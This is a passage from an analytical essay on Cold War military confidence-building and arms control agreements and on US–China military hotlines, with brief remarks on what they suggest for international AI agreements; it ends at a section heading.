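In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making repeated low passes over the American aircraft carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. American and Soviet warships were also crowding each other and sometimes colliding. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to keep such encounters from turning into battles. Three years later, in Helsinki, 35 governments agreed to announce their largest army exercises in advance. The naval agreement has changed little since 1973. The rules for armies were voluntary at first, but governments later added compulsory inspections. Two treaties that eliminated thousands of weapons followed.

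### How the naval agreement works

The agreement governs how ships and aircraft behave near each other on the high seas. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists its main rules. A captain must not hinder the other side's formations and must keep clear of ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may follow another to watch it, but not so closely as to endanger it. Crews may not shine lights at the other ship's bridge or simulate attacks, for instance by aiming guns or torpedo tubes. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or make mock attacks on them.

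Ships in sight of each other must use standard signals, so that captains can tell each other when they are about to turn. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a live-fire exercise.

Complaints go through the naval attachés at the two embassies rather than through the foreign ministries. The navies meet once a year, alternating between the two countries, to review the incidents. Chai (2003) explains in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* that the accused navy hears of a complaint well before the meeting and has time to investigate. Photographs, charts and ships' logs usually show who was at fault.

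The US Navy kept fixed minimum distances between ships out of the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement because it wanted general rules of conduct instead, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the Navy also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. The agreement therefore did not cover either navy's most secret operations.

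The first review, in Washington in May 1973, began badly because an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the American admiral, John Weinel, falsely told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. The Soviet admiral then praised Weinel's honesty around Washington. The meeting produced a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships and other civilian vessels.

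### Incident counts before and after

*A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), an article by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones that Chai cites, is the usual source for figures on incidents at sea. In the late 1960s there were more than 100 serious incidents a year. John Lehman, then secretary of the US Navy, put the number of potentially dangerous incidents between June 1982 and June 1983 at about 40 and credited the agreement with the fall.

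These numbers are hard to compare, because a "potentially dangerous" incident may not be the same as a "serious" one and the later figure covers a single year. Pedrozo gives the same fall from 100 to 40 but says it happened within two years of the agreement, almost a decade before the period Lehman described. In his short account, the historian David Winkler says only that incidents fell substantially in the first decade. His book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart's review of the same title. At the late-1960s rate, 250 incidents would have occurred in less than three years, so Winkler and Lynn-Jones can't have been counting the same thing.

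How much the risk in each encounter fell also depends on how often the two navies met. A fall from 100 incidents in 1968 to 40 in 1982 would mean that this risk had dropped by 80 percent if they met twice as often in 1982, but by only 20 percent if they met half as often. *Cold War at sea*, Winkler's doctoral dissertation, says that changes in American strategy brought the fleets into greater contact after several quiet years, but this doesn't show how contact in the early 1980s compared with the 1960s. New international rules for preventing collisions also came into force in 1977 and may have accounted for some of the fall in incidents.

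The changes that followed particular complaints are better evidence. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes Lehman as saying in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual review, "those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Most of this testimony comes from American naval officials with a stake in the agreement, but they describe changes in Soviet conduct that would be hard to attribute to better rules against collisions.

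Zhang is more skeptical in *Beyond Competition*. He argues that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. Even if he is right, the agreement was worth having because it led to complaints where there had been collisions.

### Survival without growth

The agreement worked well in crises. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war, and Pedrozo says no serious incident occurred between them.

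The naval agreement came under more strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the naval rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviet Union might then claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. He added that the review was the place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish hospitality outside the capital. According to Winkler, the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

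In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet Navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the harassment stopped. The two navies kept meeting even though, according to Jacobson's *The Crisis in Arms Control*, the Soviet Union had broken off two major arms control negotiations by January 1984.

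The agreement lasted partly because it was modest. It was not a treaty, so no president had to defend it in the Senate, and the reviews took place in private. Neither navy gave up anything it badly wanted, and both had expensive ships to protect. The Soviet Navy also cared a good deal about the agreement. Edward Melanson, a captain who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet side valued it partly because it let the Soviet Navy deal directly with the US Navy, which set it apart from the other Soviet services.

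The agreement also spread to other countries. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Chai says the idea was also a model for agreements on dangerous military activities that cover land and air forces, and the US–China maritime agreement of 1998 borrowed many of the 1972 provisions.

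But the agreement led to no limit on either fleet. It can't have helped produce SALT I, because Nixon and Brezhnev signed that a day later at the same summit. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy, 1991) describes a long list of Soviet proposals after 1986 for further measures at sea, from notice of naval exercises to zones closed to anti-submarine forces. The United States rejected nearly all of them, although it had proposed the 1972 agreement. American officials argued that the United States depended on the sea to reach its allies, while the Soviet Union did not.

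Lacy thought that exchanging information about naval exercises might be harmless or slightly useful, but that agreeing to it risked "letting in a host of other, unacceptable intrusions". So people may refuse a small step because they believe it will lead to larger ones. American officials had accepted the 1972 rules when they seemed unlikely to lead to further agreements, but by the late 1980s the Soviet Union was openly asking for more, and even exchanging data looked dangerous.

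### From Helsinki to Stockholm

On land, the main fear in Europe was a surprise attack. An army preparing to invade could call its movements an exercise, as the Soviet-led forces had done before entering Czechoslovakia in 1968. If governments announced large exercises ahead of time, an unannounced one would be a warning.

The Helsinki Final Act of August 1975 called for voluntary announcements of troop movements. Its military provisions were a small part of a long document on borders, trade and human rights. The Stockholm Document of September 1986 made the announcements compulsory and added inspections, though it was a political commitment rather than a treaty.

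| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | By invitation, if the host chooses | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

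The Helsinki rules let a government hold an exercise with 20,000 troops without telling anyone, but the Stockholm rules required it to give six weeks' notice and invite observers. A government that suspected another of holding an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection and have up to four inspectors there within 36 hours. Stockholm also mildly limited the exercises themselves by prohibiting any with more than 75,000 troops unless the government had announced it more than a year ahead.

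In 1963 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, which American negotiators considered far too few to police a nuclear test ban. Three were enough at Stockholm because 13,000 soldiers with their vehicles are much harder to hide than an underground explosion. Inspectors could also use satellite images to decide where to go.

The Helsinki Final Act had mixed results. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced an exercise called Zapad-81 without giving the number of troops, which was about 100,000. Washington accused it of breaking its commitment. But the Act also provided for follow-up meetings where dissatisfied governments could ask for more. The first, in Belgrade in 1977 and 1978, achieved almost nothing. The second, in Madrid, agreed in September 1983 to hold the Stockholm conference and specified that the new measures must be binding and verifiable and must cover Europe as far as the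 Urals.

In 1981, Brezhnev had offered to extend the zone to the Urals, and the Madrid meeting ended within days of the attack on the Korean airliner. Helsinki therefore helped produce the Stockholm conference during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. This supports the building-block theory better than anything in the hotline's history.

The conference opened in January 1984 and made little progress in its first year and a half. The Soviet Union wanted promises not to use force and resisted inspections, which it had long treated as licensed spying. In August 1986, 17 months after Gorbachev took power, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, announced in Stockholm that his government would accept inspections.

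### The treaties of 1987 and 1990

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors checked the declared bases, watched the destruction and could monitor a missile factory in each country from outside for up to 13 years.

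The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed by 22 states in November 1990, set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Between the Atlantic and the Urals each alliance could keep:

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

In 1988, NATO counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and 16,400 of its own. Equal ceilings therefore meant much larger cuts for the Warsaw Pact. The treaty also provided for inspections of military sites but excluded navies at the United States' insistence.

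### Whether Stockholm or Gorbachev made the difference

Supporters of the building-block theory can point to the order of events. In 1986, Soviet leaders accepted inspections of army exercises, which threatened few secrets. American officers carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987 without serious incident. Four months later, Gorbachev signed a treaty that let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. Soviet generals who had seen inspectors come and go had less reason to fear a larger inspection system.

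But Gorbachev had already decided to accept inspections of nuclear disarmament. In January 1986, eight months before the Stockholm Document, he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by the year 2000, with on-site inspection where necessary. The main obstacles to the missile treaty were disputes over American missile defences and Soviet missiles in Asia. In October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing on sweeping cuts at a summit in Reykjavik, but the talks failed over missile defences. The treaty became possible when Gorbachev stopped tying it to missile defence in February 1987 and agreed that July to give up the Soviet missiles in Asia as well. A Soviet general's experience of inspectors at an exercise had little bearing on either decision.

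The Americans are less likely to have needed Stockholm to get used to inspections, since they had demanded them for decades. Their demand to inspect any suspicious site at short notice had been easier to make while Moscow was certain to refuse. They withdrew it in August 1987, partly because they didn't want Soviet inspectors making the same demand in the United States.

The history of the conventional treaty supports the same conclusion. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had negotiated over troop cuts in Central Europe since 1973, but by 1989 they had agreed on none, even though the Helsinki measures had been in force for most of that time. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. New talks opened the following March and produced a treaty in 20 months.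 In Kydd's terms, Gorbachev's cuts were a costly signal, more convincing than earlier promises to announce exercises, because a government planning an attack would be unlikely to send home the tanks it needed.

At the Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration came before all three agreements, but it was a weaker signal because it limited nothing and Reagan had been saying much the same since 1982. It may have helped each leader answer advisers who thought a nuclear war could be won, but it seems to have mattered mainly because Gorbachev then acted on it. The five main nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, repeated the sentence in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and no new limits on nuclear weapons followed.

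Scholars disagree about why Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth mainly credit economic decline, which made the arms race too expensive. Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet reformers had also taken ideas from years of contact with Western scientists and disarmament activists. If so, Gorbachev's policy was partly a result of earlier cooperation. But Evangelista's evidence, like Adler's for the 1960s, supports the influence of unofficial contacts more than that of small agreements between governments.

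The Stockholm conference probably saved time in negotiating the later treaty on conventional forces. When Gorbachev took power, the conference was already in session and Western governments had already proposed inspections. The treaty adopted the conference's zone, from the Atlantic to the Urals, and officials who had negotiated inspections of military exercises knew many of the problems of inspecting tank depots. The time saved mattered because the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, less than eight months after the treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union followed in December. If the negotiators had needed another year, one of the two alliances would no longer have existed. This fits Keohane's view that institutions help governments use opportunities that the institutions did not create.

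Gorbachev's change of policy explains the timing of all three agreements. Without the Stockholm Document, he would very probably still have signed the missile treaty, but the conventional forces treaty might have come too late.

### Why some measures grow

The rules for armies expanded because the Soviet Union, which had refused Western requests for more openness, changed its position in 1986. The Soviet Union also asked for more limits at sea, but the United States never agreed, so the naval rules did not expand.

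The design of the agreements still made some difference. The naval reviews examined how well the two sides followed existing rules, whereas the Helsinki follow-up meetings could order new negotiations. A government that wanted more therefore did not have to start from nothing. The Belgrade meeting failed, but the Madrid meeting succeeded even though relations were terrible.

The two sets of rules also produced different kinds of information. Observers at an exercise learned how the other side organized its forces, which anyone planning to limit those forces would need to know. The naval talks deliberately avoided that subject. Before the first review, Weinel told his delegation to take no interest in secrets, even if the Soviet Union was building seventeen aircraft carriers. This helped the navies trust each other, but it also meant their meetings did little to prepare for limits on ships.

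The AI incident channel will resemble the naval agreement if officials use it only to explain accidents. A requirement to give notice of very large training runs would be closer to Helsinki, because each government would begin to learn what there was to limit. It would also be harder to negotiate. A government that feared what it might lead to could refuse it for the same reason the US Navy refused to announce its exercises.

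## Whether Cold War agreements made the parties relax

On 12 August 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support it. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they judged its technical drawbacks bearable. They worried most about "a euphoria in the West" that would eventually make the United States and its allies less watchful and less willing to pay for defence. This supposed effect, in which an agreement makes one side relax its military effort or vigilance, is called lulling. Figures on nuclear tests, military budgets and public opinion show how far it happened after the test ban and after SALT I.

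### The Joint Chiefs' safeguards

The Chiefs wanted four safeguards in return for their support:

- a large and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Senators wanted proof that the government would deliver these. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter of 10 September. The letter helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

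The third safeguard weakened with time. In January 1976 President Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" to test in the atmosphere, and in 1993 Congress stopped paying even for that. This looks like a delayed form of the slackening the Chiefs had feared, since it took more than twelve years to begin. By then underground tests had made atmospheric tests less important, and staying ready to conduct atmospheric tests was expensive.

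### Nuclear tests before and after the ban

The totals below cover the eight years on either side of 1963. They are sums of the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table based partly on Swedish defence research.

| | 1955–1962 | 1964–1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | 251 | 338 |
| American tests underground | 88 | 338 |
| Soviet tests | 203 | 133 |
| Soviet tests underground | 2 | 133 |

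The period before the treaty includes the pause in testing, and neither country tested in 1959 or 1960. Excluding those two years, the United States averaged 42 tests a year both before and after the treaty, while the Soviet average fell from 34 to 17. This drop probably doesn't mean Moscow relaxed, because Soviet scientists had little experience of testing underground and had to learn. The number of Soviet tests rose from 9 in 1964 to 23 in 1971.

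The prospect of a ban also led to more testing. Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, count 98 American tests in 1962, the most in any year, and another 29 by June 1963. They attribute the rush to the expected halt. They also show that the treaty ended the largest explosions, since about 141 of the 180 megatons the United States ever tested were set off in the atmosphere, where the treaty banned testing. But the Joint Chiefs had not thought the very largest weapons important.

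The 1963 test ban produced no lull in weapons development. It still allowed underground testing, which turned out to be more useful than many had expected. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963 the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would at best have been a fraction as effective against defended targets. Each missile carried several warheads, and the United States was installing them while it negotiated SALT I.

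### Spending and public fear after 1963

American defence spending fell from $54.8 billion in the 1964 fiscal year to $50.6 billion in 1965, according to the White House budget office's historical tables. This drop could be evidence for the lulling theory, but there are other explanations. Kennedy's missile build-up had passed its peak, and Matthew Bunn counts Johnson's budget cut among the conciliatory steps the two sides took in turn. By 1968 the Vietnam War had raised spending to $81.9 billion, which obscures any effect the treaty might have had in peacetime.

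Public fear of nuclear war did fall. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives Gallup figures of 64 percent for 1959 and 16 percent for 1964. Historians usually describe these as the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem. The treaty can't explain the whole drop, because the crises over Berlin and Cuba had also passed, and by 1964 many Americans thought civil rights more urgent.

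Campaigners against nuclear weapons seem to have relaxed more than the Pentagon did. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says many activists, like the wider public, took the test ban and better relations with Moscow to mean that the nuclear crisis was over, while others were exhausted. The historian Paul Boyer studied the decline in activism in *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984). In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament*, he says "the most reassuring answer" to why it declined is that the danger had really diminished, then contrasts the treaties with what was happening to the weapons.

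So the partial test ban probably did create some false assurance. It weakened the pressure for a complete ban more than it weakened American defences, which is where the Joint Chiefs had looked for the effect. This counts somewhat against the building-block theory.

Treaties can lull the general public only to a limited extent. Graham's doctoral dissertation, *The Politics of Failure* (1989), examined more than 500 American opinion surveys and found that attitudes to arms control were fairly stable. People were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of negotiations or agreements to limit them, and their opinions changed mainly in response to events. The politically active elite, less than a tenth of the public, changed its mind more quickly, and leaders often mistook its opinions for everyone's. If Graham is right, treaties lull officials and commentators more easily than voters.

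### American and Soviet forces after SALT I

The argument that arms agreements lulled the parties is more often made about the 1970s. *Democracy and Arms Control*, in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that Western governments wrongly believed SALT would restrain the Soviet Union, and so let their defence effort decline while the Soviet effort grew.

American military spending began to decline well before SALT I. Adjusted for consumer prices, it fell by about a fifth between 1968 and 1972 as troops left Vietnam. It fell by roughly another 15 percent by 1975 and then levelled off. Spending fell at about the same pace before and after the agreement, which suggests that the end of the war, tight budgets and inflation mattered more than the agreement did.

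Americans were most hostile to military spending before SALT I and became less so while the agreement was in force, the opposite of what the lulling theory predicts. In 1969, 52 percent told Gallup that the country spent too much on defence. That figure fell to 23 percent by 1977 and to 14 percent in January 1980, just after the invasion of Afghanistan.

Nuclear forces also kept growing. The United States had essentially stopped adding missiles, submarines and bombers, but it had programmes to add many more warheads to them, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*. By the Pentagon's count, American strategic warheads rose from about 5,700 in 1972 to 9,200 in 1979, and Soviet ones from about 2,500 to 5,000. The United States would probably not have added 3,500 warheads in seven years if the agreements had made it relax.

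The Soviet build-up had begun earlier too. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, American officials watched it with alarm in the late 1960s and early 1970s. After 1972 the Soviet Union introduced larger missiles with several warheads each, which SALT I allowed. But the build-up was slower than many Americans believed. In 1983 CIA analysts concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

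One part of SALT I did mislead people. The agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation did not accept. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a missile much bigger than the American definition allowed. Many in Congress felt cheated, although the Soviet Union had never promised not to deploy such missiles.

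### Buying consent with new weapons

*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass 1987) used case studies of earlier agreements to test common claims about arms control. In one chapter, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones compared the American record with the claim that agreements lull a country into reducing its military effort and the opposite claim that they stimulate it. The evidence did not show that agreements had lulled the United States into spending less. *Foreign Affairs* summed up the book's finding on this point as "quite the contrary".

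The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had an interest in the answer, commissioned the book. Comparing spending before and after the agreements also can't show what the United States would have spent without them. But some officials said their consent to SALT I depended on new weapons, which supports the stimulating effect.

In a taped conversation published by the Office of the Historian, Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, would not support ratification unless he got what he wanted on the B-1 bomber and the Trident missile submarine. In another of these transcripts, from an earlier conversation, Henry Kissinger told Nixon and Laird that any agreement must preserve the new submarine. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1972, was deeply worried by the Soviet lead in missile numbers that SALT I accepted. He said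 in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) that he backed the agreement because Nixon had promised to modernize American forces.

The administration gave supporters a similar argument. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) says the agreement would stop at least part of the Soviet programmes "while we continue our own programs".

It is harder to say how many of these weapons resulted from the agreement. Work on the B-1 and the submarine had begun before the signing, so SALT I may only have protected them from Congress. The agreement did more to bring about the sea-launched cruise missile, since Laird asked for money to develop one within weeks of the summit. Such promises could also lapse. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, though President Reagan later revived it. In June 1979, eleven days before signing SALT II, Carter approved the large MX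 missile, which went ahead even though the Senate never voted on the treaty.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argued in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that presidents with a reputation as doves have to concede more than hawks to get an arms treaty ratified, because senators trust a dove's judgement of the treaty less. To get the New START treaty through the Senate in 2010, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty.

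Making concessions to win consent for an agreement protects a country against being lulled by it, but can defeat the agreement's purpose. One contributor to *Superpower Arms Control* compared SALT to squeezing a balloon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Control and German Fears* (1987). Limits on the number of missiles led both sides to put more accurate warheads on each one. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* says that Pentagon officials and their allies in Congress often opposed limits on new weapons while the United States was temporarily ahead, blocking agreements that might have prevented the next round of the arms race.

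### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best evidence that Cold War agreements gave false assurance comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which required the American military to give up almost nothing it valued. Nixon had already given up germ weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union, after his advisers concluded that the weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons. In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the convention, which banned germ weapons altogether. It did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

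Soviet leaders approved a larger secret weapons programme in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, described in *Biohazard* (1999) how it prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces the history of the whole programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and outlasted the Cold War.

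The Soviet Union only partly deceived Western governments about its biological weapons. American newspapers reported suspicious Soviet facilities in 1975, the year the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States demanded an explanation in March 1980, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. Some American scientists found that explanation believable. From 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but by then many allies distrusted American evidence on the subject.

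The response was weak. No government complained to the Security Council. The United States spent more on defences against germ weapons in the 1980s, but its officials had little idea how large the Soviet programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Even then, George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Gorbachev privately, partly because they didn't want to damage him. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts concealed what they could. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

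The later part of this story fits Iklé's worry about what happens after detection better than it fits lulling. By the 1980s officials suspected a violation but lacked proof, and when they got it they had other business with Moscow that they valued more. Lulling better explains the 1970s, when few in Washington thought the subject deserved much attention. In 1963 the test ban took away something the Joint Chiefs wanted, so they demanded laboratories and better detection in exchange. But hardly anyone in the Pentagon wanted germ weapons by 1972, so nobody had much reason to demand safeguards, and the Senate approved the convention unanimously.

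The Biological Weapons Convention was probably no worse than having no treaty. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so the treaty did not disarm it. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s and would very likely have continued without a treaty. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a rule to hold Gorbachev and Yeltsin to, and it may have discouraged other countries from starting programmes.

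But the treaty made a secret programme more valuable, because the other side had given up its own. The lack of inspections also fed suspicion in Moscow. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too, and inspectors could have shown them that they were wrong. The treaty would have been safer with a serious effort to watch Soviet laboratories.

### When agreements create false assurance

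Few researchers seem to have tested directly whether news of an arms agreement makes people less afraid of a rival. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) found that Americans wanted less defence spending when they disliked the Soviet Union less. An agreement that improved a rival's image could therefore weaken support for defence spending, though Graham's surveys suggest that the agreement itself would usually have only a small effect.

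Experiments on climate policy test something closer to the false-assurance argument. In *Nudging out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein offered some participants a cheap measure that would enrol households in green energy by default. Those participants were less likely to support a carbon tax, which would do more but cost more. When the researchers explained how little the cheap measure would achieve, the effect disappeared. People may react differently to a foreign rival than to a tax, but the result is a reason not to overstate what small agreements would achieve.

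The historical evidence suggests that the most dangerous agreements are unverified bans on things a government can easily hide. They are more dangerous when the side that complies has no strong institution with a reason to keep looking for violations. Undefined terms also add to the danger, as they did with "heavy" missiles. The test ban and SALT I were safer because each side could largely check compliance from outside the other's territory.

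A hotline or an incident channel bans nothing, so there is less risk of one side wrongly believing that the other is complying. An unverified promise not to build a certain kind of AI model would be much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, particularly if it covered models that the American armed forces didn't want anyway. The Pentagon would then have no reason to bargain for better intelligence on Chinese laboratories before agreeing.

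## Whether US–China military safety agreements have worked since 1998

Since 1998 the United States and China have set up two hotlines and a yearly forum on safety at sea and in the air, and have agreed on written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. None of these limits weapons. They can still fail if nobody answers a hotline or pilots ignore the rules.

### What each agreement requires

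The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement followed an encounter in October 1994, when aircraft from the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea and China sent fighters towards them. The two defence ministers signed the agreement in January 1998. It was the first confidence-building mechanism between the two militaries, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026). It borrowed from the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972 but set no rules of its own for captains and pilots.

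In April 1998, the United States and China agreed to set up a telephone line between their presidents. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin used it in May to discuss India's nuclear tests. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake, and Jiang refused to speak to Clinton for a week.

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
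| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, January 1998 | A meeting of senior officers each year, with working groups in between | How ships and aircraft should behave |
| Presidents' hotline, April 1998 | A secure telephone line between the two leaders | Whether either leader takes a call |
| Defence telephone link, February 2008 | A secure line between the two defence ministries | Whether anyone answers, and how soon |
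| Notification memorandum, November 2014 | Notice of major defence policy papers, and invitations to observe some exercises | Which exercises; missile launches |
| Encounters memorandum, November 2014 | Safe distances and standard signals between warships; no simulated attacks | Coast guards, and fishing boats that work for the Chinese military |
| Annexes, September 2015 | Safe conduct between military aircraft; a procedure for using the defence link in a crisis | A minimum distance in the air; a duty to answer |

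The 2014 memoranda are political commitments rather than treaties. The memorandum on encounters mostly restates a code that about 20 Pacific navies had adopted in Qingdao, China, earlier that year. Under the annex on aircraft, crews should keep a safe separation and avoid rude language and gestures. The annex doesn't specify a distance, so two pilots can disagree about whether a close pass broke the rules.

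### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and China detained its crew of 24 for 11 days.

The maritime agreement, then three years old, was meant to prevent such accidents. American officials had complained to Beijing in December 2000 about how close Chinese pilots were flying. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, later said that Chinese fighters had intercepted American planes 44 times in the months before the collision, coming within 30 feet in six cases and within 10 feet in two. Lehman says the Soviet Navy stopped harassing American ships after similar complaints, but the complaint to Beijing did not prevent the collision.

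The channels were of little use afterwards either. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but he could not get his calls returned. Chinese diplomats did not meet him until that night, about twelve hours after the collision. The presidents do not appear to have used their hotline. Diplomats settled the matter with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without clearance. Officers did not meet under the maritime agreement to discuss the collision until September.

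Washington has also treated military contact as a favour it can withhold, though it has refused contact less often than Beijing. After the crew came home, Rumsfeld cut back military exchanges with China and had his office review the remaining ones case by case. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in protest at its military build-up in the South China Sea.

### Refused calls in 2022 and 2023

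Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China claims the island and responded with large military exercises around it. On 5 August its foreign ministry cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings under the maritime agreement. Some later accounts, including UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, say Beijing also suspended a hotline. The ministry did not list a hotline, but Chinese military leaders left American calls unanswered that week.

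Beijing therefore suspended the safety forum just as its ships and aircraft were operating in unusual numbers around Taiwan. The gap between meetings was longer than the suspension itself. The last meeting beforehand was in December 2021, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, and the next was in April 2024.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said it was a spy balloon, while China said it was a weather balloon blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China's defence ministry said it refused the call because the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

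This was a serious failure, because military hotlines are meant for events like an unexpected use of force. But the missed call did little harm, since nobody expected China to retaliate with force over a balloon. A missed call after a collision near Taiwan could be far more dangerous.

Chinese commanders do answer calls when they want information badly enough. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the US would not attack. Li took that call and another in January 2021, after a mob had stormed the US Capitol. Relations were very poor both times. China seems to have taken the 2020 call because it was frightened and had something to learn, whereas refusing a call after the balloon incident in February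 2023 let it protest while giving up little.

### How often dangerous encounters happen

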